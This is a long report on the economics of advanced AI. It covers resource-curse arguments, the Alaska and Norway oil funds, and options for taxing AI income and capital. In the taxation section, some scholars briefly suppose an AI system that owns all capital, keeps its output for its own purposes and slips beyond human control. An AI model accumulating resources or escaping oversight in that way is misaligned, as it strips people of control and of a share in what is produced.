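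The last premise is that states and companies will then have no reason to invest in people. According to Drago and Laine, powerful organisations look after people who bring in money or who can threaten their hold on power. Suppose a government spends $150,000 on educating a child who will later pay $400,000 in tax. The schooling is a good investment even for a government that cares only about revenue. If AI leaves that child without a job in adulthood and they pay no tax, the government never recovers the $150,000. Parents may still want human teachers, but they will have no wages to pay them with, and the state will have no financial reason to pay instead. A state that taxed AI companies to fund a basic income might also fall behind rivals that left the money in the industry.

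Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one from oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to staff its army and offices.

The research on oil supports only part of this. Ross points out that writers often conflate two claims, that oil makes governments less democratic and that it makes them worse at developing the economy. He tested only the first. The rentier effect even implies that rulers spend generously to keep people quiet. As an example of poverty despite resource wealth, Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has $24 trillion of untapped minerals while nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. This is a weak example, because untapped minerals earn a government nothing and the country has also suffered long wars.

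### Carvalho's route to a similar outcome

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on oil. He describes a worst case that he considers possible but not the most likely outcome, and he argues for it without a formal model. Three processes drive this worst case.

One is economic concentration. Governments fear falling behind China and need growth to pay for pensions and health care, so they finance AI companies and exempt them from ordinary rules. With cheap capital, these companies can more easily buy energy suppliers, chipmakers and other businesses. They can also take the profits of customers that depend on their systems and can't easily switch.

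Workers could also lose their leverage. Carvalho argues that European elites accepted wider voting rights and welfare states partly because strikes and riots threatened production and their own safety. AI could make workers unnecessary and revolts harder to carry out. He cites research showing that Chinese local governments respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these systems reduce unrest. Existing taxes could also raise much less money. A family that owns a car factory now pays tax on its profits, its employees' wages and the things it buys. If it converted the factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house, it would buy and sell very little and pay almost none of these taxes. A tax on land or on the robots would still reach the family, but only if someone had the power to impose it.

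The remaining process is a collapse in human skill. If an AI system improves from beating half of human programmers to beating 85 per cent, fewer students bother to learn programming. The next generation is therefore worse at it, and the same system now beats 95 per cent. Employers automate more, and still fewer people learn. This seems the weakest part of Carvalho's case for economic collapse. Less skilled people would have less bargaining power, but total output would fall only if AI did the work worse than skilled people would have done it.

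Carvalho concedes that concentration would be much less severe if advanced AI became cheap to build and run. But he thinks workers would lose their leverage anyway, because a thousand factory owners with cheap AI would have no more need for workers than four giant companies would. Goldstein and Salib's argument that AI is not a natural monopoly therefore does not address his main worry.

### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

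One objection to the claim that AI companies will have no reason to care about people is that these companies seem to need customers with money, whereas an oil state can sell to foreigners even if its own people are poor. Drago and Laine reply that companies and rich owners can trade with one another in land, energy, computing and robots, and that production will serve their goals, whether security, pleasure or a colony on Mars. The two writers also expect most businesses that serve ordinary consumers to shrink.

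Companies would not recover the cost of a basic income through extra sales. Suppose a company pays $100 in tax to fund one, and people spend 5 per cent of that money on its products. The company gets $5 back and has to supply goods in return. Even if all companies together got the whole $100 back, they would have given away $100 worth of goods. A shopkeeper who needs customers may support a basic income that someone else pays for, but the owners who have to pay for it won't be persuaded by their own need for customers.

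AI also needs skilled staff, who can leave for a rival, whereas an oilfield stays where it is. This need for staff challenges the premise that AI will replace labour. Drago and Laine agree that technology workers have used their bargaining power to win high salaries and perks, but they expect that power to disappear once companies can copy an AI researcher as often as they like. Until then, it protects the researchers but not the call-centre workers whose jobs they automate.

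AI may also bring governments less revenue than oil does. A government can tax an oilfield heavily because the oil can't leave, but an AI company can record its profits in a tax haven, as Carvalho points out. Countries outside the United States and China could therefore lose their income tax revenue without gaining much from AI. They would then be worse off than oil states, with neither productive workers nor rents.

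A more serious objection is that today's democracies already have elections and courts. Even if a government no longer needs people's taxes, it still needs their votes. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, the best-known case, had a stable democracy, honest officials and a free press before it found oil, and it saved the revenue in a public fund.

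Drago and Laine reply that few countries are governed as well as Norway and that freedom has been declining worldwide for 19 years. They also doubt that institutions can resist strong incentives indefinitely, especially if an executive equipped with AI can act faster than courts and legislatures. The oil evidence supports their critics on this point, because it suggests a working democracy can survive a windfall. But Norwegians kept their jobs, and about 70 per cent of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil. No country has yet tested whether democracy survives when hardly anyone's work is needed.

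Some dictatorships also share their oil wealth. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource rents of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who ruled them for decades took power. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, a small group around the president kept the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt.

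This weakens the claim that rents lead governments to neglect their people, since similar rents led to opposite results. Drago and Laine answer that a frightened ruler still has no economic reason to care about people, could return to repression later, and could use AI surveillance and armed drones to make revolt hopeless. A return to repression may be a long way off, since Oman's services improved for four decades. The point about surveillance and drones is stronger, because these tools could remove the threat of revolt that made the bargain possible. If Eibl and Hertog are right, people should most fear losing the power to threaten a government, and a government's need for their taxes is only one source of that power.

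### The remedies, and why their order matters

Drago and Laine summarise their programme as "avert, diffuse, democratize", and they explain the order by starting from the last step. They argue that good institutions won't last unless people remain economically useful, so AI must spread widely. But spreading powerful AI makes terrorism and cyberattacks easier, and a disaster would lead governments to put the technology under central control, so defences must come before wide access.

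To avert disasters, they want governments to fund crash programmes like the one that sped up COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. These would screen orders for synthetic DNA, monitor sewage for new diseases and make software more secure.

To spread AI, they favour open-weight models, cheap local computing and tools that help people work instead of replacing them. They also want laws that stop AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. They admit that this would only delay the problem. In the long run, each person would have an AI agent that reflects their judgement and taste and earns an income for them, which the state could tax as it taxes wages now. It is unclear why most people's agents would earn much. If millions offered similar services, competition would push their prices down towards the cost of the computing, and the owners of the chips would collect any rent.

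Drago and Laine propose democratising institutions through campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, and faster courts and legislatures. Carvalho would choose some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its councils, because a narrow elite would find it harder to capture randomly chosen citizens. He also wants competition authorities to limit how much of the economy any one person controls. In his example, an investor buys 51 per cent of a company, which buys 51 per cent of others, and so on, until the investor controls $300 billion worth of companies but is entitled to only 30 per cent of their profits. He argues that democracies outside the United States should build their own AI systems so that American companies can't cut them off.

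Drago and Laine also say governments should be ready to create a sovereign wealth fund with stakes in highly automated companies, or a constitutional duty to meet basic needs, in case many people lose their economic value. By their own reasoning, being ready is not enough, because voters have a better chance of getting such a fund while employers and governments still need them than after they lose their jobs.

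## Sharing oil wealth in Alaska and Norway

Alaska and Norway both put oil money into public funds, and people who want a similar fund for AI often cite them as models. Alaska sends part of its fund's earnings to every resident in cash, while Norway spends the money on public services. Both set up their funds before most of the oil money had arrived and while almost everyone still depended on wages.

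### How Alaska saves its oil money

In 1969 Alaska sold drilling rights on its northern coast for $900 million, more than the state's annual budget. Kaznacheev (2026), an economist who wants other countries to copy Alaska, writes in the history *From Oil Wells to Citizens’ Wealth* that politicians soon spent the money. In 1976, a year before oil began to flow through a new pipeline, voters approved an amendment to the state constitution by a large majority.

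The amendment puts at least 25 per cent of the state's mineral royalties, lease payments and bonuses into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state can spend the fund's earnings, but it cannot spend the principal without amending the constitution again. A later law raised the share to 50 per cent for leases issued after 1979, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. These percentages apply only to what companies pay Alaska as the owner of the oil. Taxes on oil production and profits go into the ordinary budget, so the fund receives a smaller share of total oil revenue.

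The fund held $734,000 in 1977 and $89.3 billion in April 2026, or about $120,000 for each of Alaska's 740,000 residents. Its managers invest around the world in shares, bonds, property and private companies, and the investments have earned $114.5 billion since the fund began.

In 1980 Alaska's legislature decided to pay part of the earnings to residents, with larger payments for those who had lived in the state longest. The United States Supreme Court ruled that this treated newcomers unequally, so in 1982 everyone received the same $1,000. From 1983 to 2015 the payment followed a formula described in the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The fund's managers added up its net income for the past five years and took 21 per cent of the total. They transferred half of that amount to a dividend account, and the state divided the money equally among eligible residents,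 including children. If the fund earned $3 billion a year for five years, 21 per cent of the $15 billion total would be $3.15 billion, and half of that would be $1.575 billion. With 630,000 people eligible, each would get $2,500.

Alaska based each dividend on five years of the fund's income, so one bad year on the stock market didn't wipe out the payment. Someone who has collected every dividend since 1982 has received about $54,000 in total, according to *Permanent Fund Has Been Permanent for 50 Years* (Persily, 2026).

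### How politicians came to set the payment

In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the $1.36 billion that the legislature approved for dividends, to avoid drawing more deeply on the state's savings. Each resident received $1,022, about half the amount set by the formula. One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature guarantee the dividend by law, so that the governor could not cut it with a veto.

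The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed. The state's constitution generally forbids reserving revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted each year's legislature and governor to control spending. The court held that the 1976 amendment exempted the royalties paid into the fund but not the earnings paid out of it. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it.

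In 2018 the legislature began using the fund's earnings to pay for government as well. The state may now withdraw up to 5 per cent of the fund's five-year average value, and legislators divide the money between dividends and government spending. The old dividend formula is still law, but legislators do not follow it.

The payment has since varied with politics and the oil price. The Juneau Empire's *This year's official Permanent Fund dividend* reports that it fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023. The Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists the latest payment as $1,200.

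| Year | Payment per person | Energy relief included |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 | about $650 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | none |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | none |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 |

Sabbatini (2026) reports in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* that Alaska's 2025 payment was the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation, and that the extra $200 in 2026 came from high oil prices during the war with Iran.

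*Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund* (Bohrer, 2025) reports that the old formula would have given each resident about $3,800 in 2025. That would have cost roughly $2.3 billion of a $3.8 billion withdrawal from the fund. Legislators said they could afford only $1,000 per resident if they also increased school funding and limited the use of savings. The fund now provides about two-thirds of the state's general revenue.

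Alaska has no income tax, and cutting the dividend works like a tax of the same amount on every resident. A cut of $2,800 per person costs a family of four $11,200, which is 28 per cent of a $40,000 income but less than 3 per cent of a $400,000 income. Keithley (2026), who advocates larger dividends, argues in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* that these cuts hurt middle- and lower-income families most. These figures support his argument, although poorer families would also lose from cuts to schools.

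The past decade suggests that Alaskan politicians can cut the dividend and survive, although Kaznacheev repeats the common saying that it is the "third rail" of the state's politics. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend, yet legislators have paid less than the formula sets every year since. The principal has been safer because spending it would take another popular vote. Anyone designing an AI dividend on Alaska's model would have to decide whether to protect the payments in the same way as the principal. That would stop politicians from cutting them, but it could also force a state to close schools to fund the payments.

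### What the dividend did to work

A common objection to giving everyone money is that people will work less. Alaska is a good place to test this because it has paid residents a dividend for decades. But nearly every resident receives the dividend, so researchers can't compare Alaskans who get it with similar Alaskans who don't.

In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a *synthetic control*, an average of other states weighted to resemble Alaska before the dividend began. For employment, they combined Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota to match Alaska's employment rate, industries, ages and education from 1977 to 1981. They used the average's employment rate after 1981 to estimate what Alaska's would have been without the dividend.

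Between 1982 and 2014, the share of Alaskans aged 16 or over who had a job was on average only 0.1 percentage points higher than in the synthetic Alaska, with a margin of error from 3.0 points lower to 3.3 points higher. The share working part-time was 1.8 points higher, with a margin from 0.4 to 3.2 points. About 10 per cent of Alaskans had worked part-time before, so this was an increase of 17 per cent. Married women accounted for much of it. Some people probably moved from full-time to part-time jobs, but others may have taken part-time jobs instead of not working.

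To check whether chance could explain these differences, Jones and Marinescu repeated the comparison for every state and for many other starting years, 1,836 times in all. About 94 per cent of these comparisons gave a larger difference in employment than the real one, but only 2 per cent gave a larger difference in part-time work.

They attribute the steady employment rate to Alaskans spending the dividend locally, which creates jobs. Studies of lottery winners suggest that payments of this size would lower the employment rate by about 1.7 percentage points, because some people would choose to work less. Research on local spending suggests that it would add back about 1.0 point. Feinberg and Kuehn, who compared Alaskans with one another using changes in the dividend and differences in family size, found that people worked less when they received more. This comparison leaves out the jobs that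 everyone's spending creates, so both results can be right.

Jones and Marinescu provide good evidence against a large fall in employment, but not against a modest one. Their margin of error allows for a drop of 3 percentage points, or about one job in twenty. The average family received about $3,900 a year, too little to live on, so the study can't show what people would do with a full basic income. If AI did most of the work, though, a payment that discouraged people from working would be much less of a problem.

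### What it did to poverty and inequality

*A rising tide that lifts all boats* (Berman, 2024) reports that the dividend reduced the number of Alaskans below the US poverty line by 20 to 40 per cent. Without it, about 15 per cent of the state's children would have lived in poor families instead of 10 per cent. Among Indigenous people in rural Alaska, it cut the poverty rate from 28 per cent to less than 22 per cent. These effects have weakened since 2000 as inflation has eroded the value of the payments.

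These estimates come from subtracting the dividend from people's incomes and counting how many would then be poor. They assume people would have earned the same without the dividend. Jones and Marinescu's results make this plausible but don't prove it.

The dividend did much less to reduce inequality. Berman found that it lowered the Gini coefficient by only 0.02, on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. An extra $6,000 can lift a family of four with an income of $28,000 out of poverty, but a family with $300,000 gets the same amount, so the dollar gap between them doesn't change.

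Kozminski and Baek (2017), in *Can an oil-rich economy reduce its income inequality?*, used yearly figures for Alaska from 1963 to 2012 and found instead that dividends tended to make inequality worse. That could happen if richer families invested the money while poorer ones spent it on heating and food. But with data from only one state, it is hard to separate the dividend's effect from everything else that changed inequality during those decades. The small reduction Berman found is the more reliable estimate of the direct effect. Neither study suggests that equal payments of this size would offset a large shift of income from workers to the owners of AI.

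### How Norway taxes its oil

The Norwegian state owns the oil and gas under its seabed and takes most of the profit. Oil companies pay tax at 78 per cent, which combines the ordinary 22 per cent company tax with a special petroleum tax that adds 56 points. Such a high rate would normally discourage investment, but under the special tax a company can deduct the whole cost of an investment in the year it spends the money.

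Suppose a company spends $100 million on a field that later brings in $150 million. Leaving aside the ordinary company tax, the deduction saves it $56 million at the start. If it has no other profits to deduct the cost from, the state pays it the $56 million in cash. Later it pays 56 per cent of the $150 million, or $84 million. The company has put in $44 million of its own money and kept $66 million, a return of 50 per cent, which is what it would have earned with no special tax. In effect the state has bought 56 per cent of the project. The company can still earn its normal return, and the state collects more than half of any economic rent.

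The Norwegian state also owns shares in many fields and about two-thirds of Equinor, the country's largest oil company. It puts all its net income from petroleum into the Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the oil fund, whereas Alaska saves only part of its royalties.

Norway's oil fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about $2.45 trillion, or nearly $440,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people. The fund now grows mainly through investment returns. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* gives a return of 2,362 billion kroner in 2025, seven times the oil money the government added that year.

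### Saving abroad and spending 3 per cent

Norway's central bank invests the fund entirely abroad, about 70 per cent of it in shares. If the government spent all the oil money at home, wages and the value of the krone would rise, and other exporters would struggle to sell their goods. Foreign investments also protect Norwegians against a slump in their own economy.

Since 2001, Norwegian governments have followed a rule that limits average spending from the fund to its expected return after inflation. They first estimated this return at 4 per cent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 per cent in 2017. The fund has earned 4.3 per cent a year after inflation and costs since 1998, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*, so spending 3 per cent should leave the principal intact. Three per cent of the fund's present value is about 660 billion kroner a year, or $13,000 per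 Norwegian.

The rule lets the government spend more in a recession and less in a boom. It is a political agreement, not part of the constitution, so a majority in parliament could abandon it. It also leaves public services exposed to stock markets. In the third quarter of 2026, the fund's value fell by 670 billion kroner, partly because of exchange rates. That is slightly more than the rule would allow the government to spend in a year.

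### What Norway does with its votes

Norway's oil fund may own at most 10 per cent of the voting shares in a listed company, and it usually owns much less. It votes at nearly all shareholders' meetings and publishes its votes in advance. In November 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth $1 trillion, but more than three-quarters of the votes were in favour.

The Ministry of Finance sets the fund's ethical rules, which exclude producers of tobacco and nuclear weapons and companies that depend heavily on coal. The central bank can also exclude a company over serious harm to people or the environment, usually on the advice of an independent ethics council. In November 2025 parliament suspended these exclusions while a committee reviewed the rules, because the government feared the fund might have to sell its shares in the largest technology companies.

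Norway's example weakens the hope that public ownership would make AI companies behave better. When a country depends on returns from a few companies, it becomes expensive to sell their shares or support regulation that would reduce their profits. Norway owns a little over 1 per cent of NVIDIA, which gives Norwegians a claim on perhaps $650 million of its latest quarterly profit but almost no say in who gets its chips.

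### Why Norway sends no cheques

Norway's oil money pays for roughly a quarter of state spending, including hospitals, schools and pensions. If the government instead gave each resident $13,000 a year from this money, it would have to raise other taxes by the same amount per person or cut those services. Alaska's legislators face the same choice every spring.

Services also give more to people who need more. A cancer patient may use $200,000 of treatment in a year while a healthy neighbour uses none, and a cheque of $13,000 would not replace insurance against that cost. Norwegians had built a welfare state, and broadly supported paying for it collectively, before the fund existed, so using the fund to help finance it required no new system.

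The argument for cheques is partly political. Kaznacheev believes that people who receive a payment watch more closely how the government manages their money. Jay Hammond, the Alaska governor who championed the dividend, hoped it would have this effect. But Norway has saved far more per person without paying a dividend, which suggests that trusted institutions can protect a fund at least as well as cheques can.

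Norway's choice to spend oil money on public services would suit an AI economy less well if many people lost their wages, because they would need money for food and housing as well as free hospitals and schools. A fund that had to provide both cash and services would need to be much larger.

Even Norway's fund would be small if it had to support a large country. By Parekh's figures, it is worth about as much as Anthropic and OpenAI together. If the American public owned both companies outright, each of 340 million people would have about $7,200 of shares, and spending 3 per cent of their value each year would give each person $216. The payments would become substantial only if the companies grew many times more valuable or the public also owned much of the rest of the economy.

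### Why AI is harder to share than oil

Alaska and Norway owned their oil before any company had spent money on extracting it, so they could set the terms in advance. A company that rejected the terms couldn't take the oil elsewhere. AI companies already own their models and have bought or rented their chips, so a government that wants a share has to tax, buy or seize private property. An AI company can also record its profits in a tax haven or build its next data centre in another country.

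Oil is also easy to measure. Officials can count the barrels, and Norway has a public board that sets a reference price for crude, so companies can't avoid tax by selling cheaply to their own subsidiaries. Advanced AI has no such reference price. If a lab keeps its best model for its own research, as leading labs sometimes do, it may gain a great deal without selling anything a government could tax.

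A developer with sales of $80 billion a year and costs of $90 billion could still be worth $1 trillion if investors expect it to dominate the market later. Even a 78 per cent tax on its profits would raise nothing. A royalty of 12.5 per cent on sales, a common rate for Alaskan oil, would raise $10 billion but double the company's loss to $20 billion. The public could claim part of the expected profits by taking shares, but it would lose money if those expectations proved wrong. This problem is smaller at NVIDIA, which already makes enormous profits.

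The reasons for saving the income also differ. Alaska and Norway save because a barrel sold today won't be available to the next generation. Using an AI model doesn't deplete it, but its owner's rent may disappear even sooner than an oilfield's if rivals can match the model within months. A government that collected such rent would therefore still be unwise to treat it as permanent income.

### The public's claim on AI

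The public's claim on AI seems weaker than its claim on oil, because AI companies built their models but oil companies did not create the oil. Supporters of an AI dividend reply that AI companies built the models from things other people had made or paid for.

Governments funded much of the early research on neural networks, the technique behind today's models. The United States Navy supported Frank Rosenblatt's work in the 1950s, and Canadian public money helped sustain Geoffrey Hinton's decades later, when few companies were interested. Developers then trained their models on books, news articles, computer code and online discussions written by millions of people, most of whom received nothing for this use.

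The revolutionary writer Thomas Paine made a similar argument about land in the 1790s, and Kaznacheev traces the idea behind Alaska's dividend to him. Paine held that because the earth originally belonged to everyone, a farmer owed the community rent for the land itself but was entitled to keep the value his work had added. Under the same principle, AI companies would keep the reward for their own research and investment but pay for their use of what belongs to everyone.

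Nobody knows how large that payment should be. A surveyor can estimate what a field would be worth uncultivated, but an AI model would be worth nothing without human writing or without chips and engineers, so the writing's share of its value can't be estimated the same way. Public research contributed to smartphones and many medicines as well as AI, and governments usually recover its cost through ordinary taxes. That research may justify taxing all profitable companies more heavily, but it is a weak reason to single out AI.

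Writing also differs from oil in that many developers can train on the same public text, while an oil company earns rent because its licence keeps competitors out of the field. If AI developers compete hard, much of the text's value reaches users through cheaper and better AI. The claim for a dividend is stronger where a few companies can keep prices high, and strongest for people, such as some translators, whose own work trained the system that replaced them.

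The claim also extends beyond the countries where AI companies are based. Norwegians can reasonably say that the oil under their seabed belongs to them, but people all over the world wrote the text in AI training data. An American fund that paid only Americans would exclude most of those writers.

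## Taxing AI

A government that owns no AI companies can still tax them, their owners or their customers. Most governments now rely far more on taxing workers. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) says that about three-quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour. If AI moved income from workers to the owners of capital, this revenue would shrink relative to the economy just as more people needed help.

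In a longer paper, *Public finance in the age of AI* (2026), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider what could replace it. They imagine two stages. In stage 1, AI does more and more of the work, but people still own the machines and consume most of what they produce. In stage 2, AI systems use much of the output themselves, to build data centres, power plants and more AI, so little of it reaches people. They don't treat either stage as certain. Korinek sits unpaid on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the work.

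### The most that a tax on wages can raise

A wage tax of zero raises nothing, and neither does one of 100 per cent, because nobody would work for pay. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a government could raise between these extremes, as a share of the economy's output:

maximum revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is the labour share. The *elasticity of labour supply*, ε, measures how much more or less people work when their take-home pay changes. If it is 0.5, people work about 5 per cent less when their take-home pay falls by 10 per cent.

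Suppose the labour share is two-thirds and the wage tax is 75 per cent, so workers keep 25 cents of each dollar. Raising the tax to 76 per cent brings in about 1.3 per cent more revenue from the same wages. But workers now keep 24 cents instead of 25, a cut of 4 per cent, so they work 2 per cent less. Output falls by only two-thirds of that, or 1.3 per cent, because machines do part of the production. The gain and the loss cancel out, so a 75 per cent tax raises the most revenue. It collects three-quarters of labour's two-thirds share, which is half of all output.

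The same calculation gives much less when labour earns a smaller share:

| Labour share | Wage tax that raises the most | Maximum revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 75% | 50% |
| One-fifth | 91% | 18% |
| One-twentieth | 98% | 5% |

American governments now collect about 25 per cent of GDP in taxes. With a labour share of one-fifth, even a 91 per cent tax on wages would raise less than that. The true limits are probably a little lower than the formula gives, because it holds the amount of capital fixed, although companies would invest less if people worked less.

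Revenue from wage taxes could still rise in dollars, since AI may make output much larger. If output grew tenfold, as Russell hopes, while labour's share fell to one-twentieth of output, wage taxes could raise at most about 5 per cent of the larger economy, equal to about half of today's output. A government could afford its present services, but it could not use wage taxes to share much of the new wealth with people who had lost their jobs.

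### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes in stage 1, such as sales taxes and value-added tax (VAT), which most rich countries already have. A consumption tax falls on existing wealth as well as wages. If a government puts a 25 per cent tax on everything people buy, a worker who earns $50,000 can buy $40,000 worth of goods, the same as if the wage had been taxed at 20 per cent. A retired shareholder with $1 million in savings can buy $800,000 worth, the same as if the government had taken 20 per cent of the savings. In general, a constant consumption tax at rate *t* has the same effect as a tax of *t* ÷ (1 + *t*) on wages and a one-off tax at that rate on the wealth people already own.

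A constant consumption tax also leaves the reward for saving unchanged. With the 25 per cent tax, $100 buys $80 worth of goods today. Invested at 5 per cent, it buys $84 worth next year, which is 5 per cent more. A 20 per cent tax on investment income would cut the return to 4 per cent. Over thirty years, the $100 would grow to $324 instead of $432, and many people would save less. Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, a government can always replace a tax on the normal return to capital with a higher consumption tax and leave nobody worse off. They assume that people can borrow freely and that their earning ability never changes, which makes the proof a weaker guide to policy.

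If nobody earned wages, a consumption tax in this model would have no harmful effect. A rate of 900 per cent would amount to taking 90 per cent of existing wealth, and if the government shared the proceeds equally, people would consume nearly equal amounts. Real governments could not go so far, because people would buy on the black market or make things at home. Korinek and Lockwood therefore accept some tax on capital income once consumption taxes reach their practical limit. They would also tax easily monitored digital services more heavily than goods that people can sell illegally.

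Consumption taxes take the largest share of income from people who spend everything they earn. Under a 25 per cent tax, a family that earns $40,000 and spends all of it, tax included, pays $8,000 in tax, a fifth of its income. An investor who earns $100 million and spends $5 million pays $1 million, a hundredth of their income. Equal cash payments to everyone could reverse this, as could taxing each person's income minus savings at rising rates.

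Neither remedy reaches a fortune that its owner never spends. The founder of an AI company who keeps all his shares pays no consumption tax on them, but he can use them to control the company and gain political influence. Korinek and Lockwood's argument is about who gets to consume, but anyone worried about the power that hoarding brings has a reason to support taxing wealth directly.

### Taxing rent

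A tax on all profit can discourage investment, whereas a tax on only economic rent does not, because it leaves owners their normal return. Suppose a $100 million data centre must earn its owners $5 million a year to be worth building. If the government takes half of all profit, the owners of a data centre expected to earn $8 million a year would keep only $4 million, so nobody would build it.

Korinek and Lockwood expect rent taxes to matter more as AI advances. Capital now receives only about a third of output, so governments gain little by working out which part of its income is rent. They would gain much more if capital received nearly all of it. Possible sources of rent include land, radio spectrum, datasets that nobody can reproduce, and monopoly power over AI itself.

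Rent is difficult to distinguish from a reward for risk. Suppose ten companies each spend $10 billion trying to build a better model. Nine fail and one earns $110 billion. The winner seems to have made an enormous rent, but the ten together spent $100 billion and got back $110 billion, an ordinary return for such a gamble. If companies expected a heavy tax on the winner and no help for the losers, they would not try. A government can avoid this by sharing losses as well as profits, as Norway does with oil, but it would have to pay large sums to failed AI companies.

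### A levy on existing wealth

A one-off levy on existing capital has a similar appeal. The owners of a finished data centre can't undo their investment, so a government could take half its value without reducing the number of data centres that already exist. In theory this is better than taxing the returns to capital every year, but only if nobody expects the levy and everyone believes it won't be repeated.

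A government can hardly make investors believe that it will impose a levy only once, because the same argument will apply to the data centres built a few years later. If investors think there is a one-in-five chance each year of losing half of a $100 million data centre, they expect to lose $10 million a year. They will then build only if they expect profits of about $15 million a year, instead of $5 million. Economists call this a problem of *time consistency*, because the best policy after people have invested differs from the policy that would have persuaded them to invest.

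A surprise levy is also hard to arrange in a democracy, since a legislature usually debates a tax for months, which gives owners time to move their money. Korinek and Lockwood add that owners would regard the levy as expropriation, and they don't recommend it. But they concede that an unexpected rise in consumption tax is also a hidden levy on existing wealth. The consumption tax they prefer therefore gets part of its efficiency from the same surprise. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed an open, one-off levy that AI companies would pay in shares.

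### When AI systems keep what they produce

Consumption taxes would fail in stage 2 because hardly anyone would consume the output. Korinek and Lockwood imagine an AI system that owns all the capital and either reinvests what it produces or uses it for its own purposes. The same mathematics could describe a few human owners who already have everything they want and reinvest nearly all their profits.

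The government must then tax the capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing forest. Suppose AI capital worth $100 trillion grows to $120 trillion in a year. If the government takes half, people receive $60 trillion now, but the capital shrinks to $60 trillion, which reduces future revenue. If the government takes 4 per cent, people receive $4.8 trillion, but the capital grows to $115.2 trillion and next year's revenue is larger.

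In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4 per cent a year. The tax applies to the whole stock of capital, not to its profits. The best rate does not depend on how fast AI grows. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes people in the future richer, so they need the extra money less. These two effects cancel out exactly under the model's assumption about how much people value additional consumption.

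The best tax rate depends heavily on how willing people are to wait for a larger harvest. If they are less willing, Korinek and Lockwood find that the best rate is about 11 per cent when capital grows by 20 per cent a year, and their formula gives 31 per cent if capital doubles every year. In the simplest model, a government that gave future consumption the same weight as present consumption would hardly tax AI at all and would leave people living now with almost nothing. The harvesting argument shows what the choice of rate depends on, but it does not justify writing 4 per cent into law.

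In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), the economist Matthew Weinzierl asks why an AI system beyond human control would allow people to tax it. If people were still in control, he thinks they could tax capital without much difficulty. The same question applies to a few human owners with their own robots and security forces, as in Carvalho's worst case. A harvest tax assumes that the state can still force whoever owns the capital to pay.

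### Whether to tax capital sooner

Weinzierl also thinks Korinek and Lockwood are too reluctant to tax capital in the meantime. Most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and company profits, although the standard theory advises against taxing the normal return. He argues that these taxes persuade people that the economic system is legitimate, and that this may be worth far more than the investment the taxes discourage. The benefit would grow if the owners of AI became very rich, while the lost investment would matter less in a world of plenty. His argument is plausible, but he doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

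In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that once machines can run without workers, rising wages will not limit how much richer the machines' owners can become than everyone else. The richest families save the largest part of their income, so their share of all wealth could keep growing for generations. They conclude that a steeply progressive tax on capital would be almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The tax would have to be global, because owners could otherwise move their capital to countries without it.

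A high consumption tax would limit how much these families could consume, but their fortunes would still grow. An annual wealth tax would slow that growth. If a fortune earns 5 per cent a year and its owner spends almost nothing, it grows more than fourfold in thirty years. With a 3 per cent wealth tax, it grows by about 80 per cent. But the tax takes three-fifths of a 5 per cent return, so it discourages saving far more than most income taxes do. Whether it is still worthwhile depends largely on whether concentrated wealth is harmful even when nobody spends it.

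Weinzierl and Korinek also disagree about how to spend the money. Korinek and Lockwood's model gives everyone an equal payment. Weinzierl suspects that a large basic income would not help people cope with the loss of their careers, and would rather subsidise work that is meaningful but badly paid. Korinek and Lockwood reply that payments should depend on work only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as friendships, a structured day or political stability. People may well overlook some of these benefits, but a government would struggle to tell meaningful jobs from pointless ones taken only for the subsidy.

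### Five AI taxes, sorted by what they tax

Politicians have proposed taxes on things such as tokens, robots and chips. Korinek and Lockwood sort these taxes by whether they fall on services people consume or on capital used in production.

| Tax | What it falls on | When Korinek and Lockwood would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax on consumers | Text, images and other AI output that people buy for themselves | Stage 1 |
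| Digital services tax | Consumers' subscriptions to AI assistants and similar services | Stage 1 |
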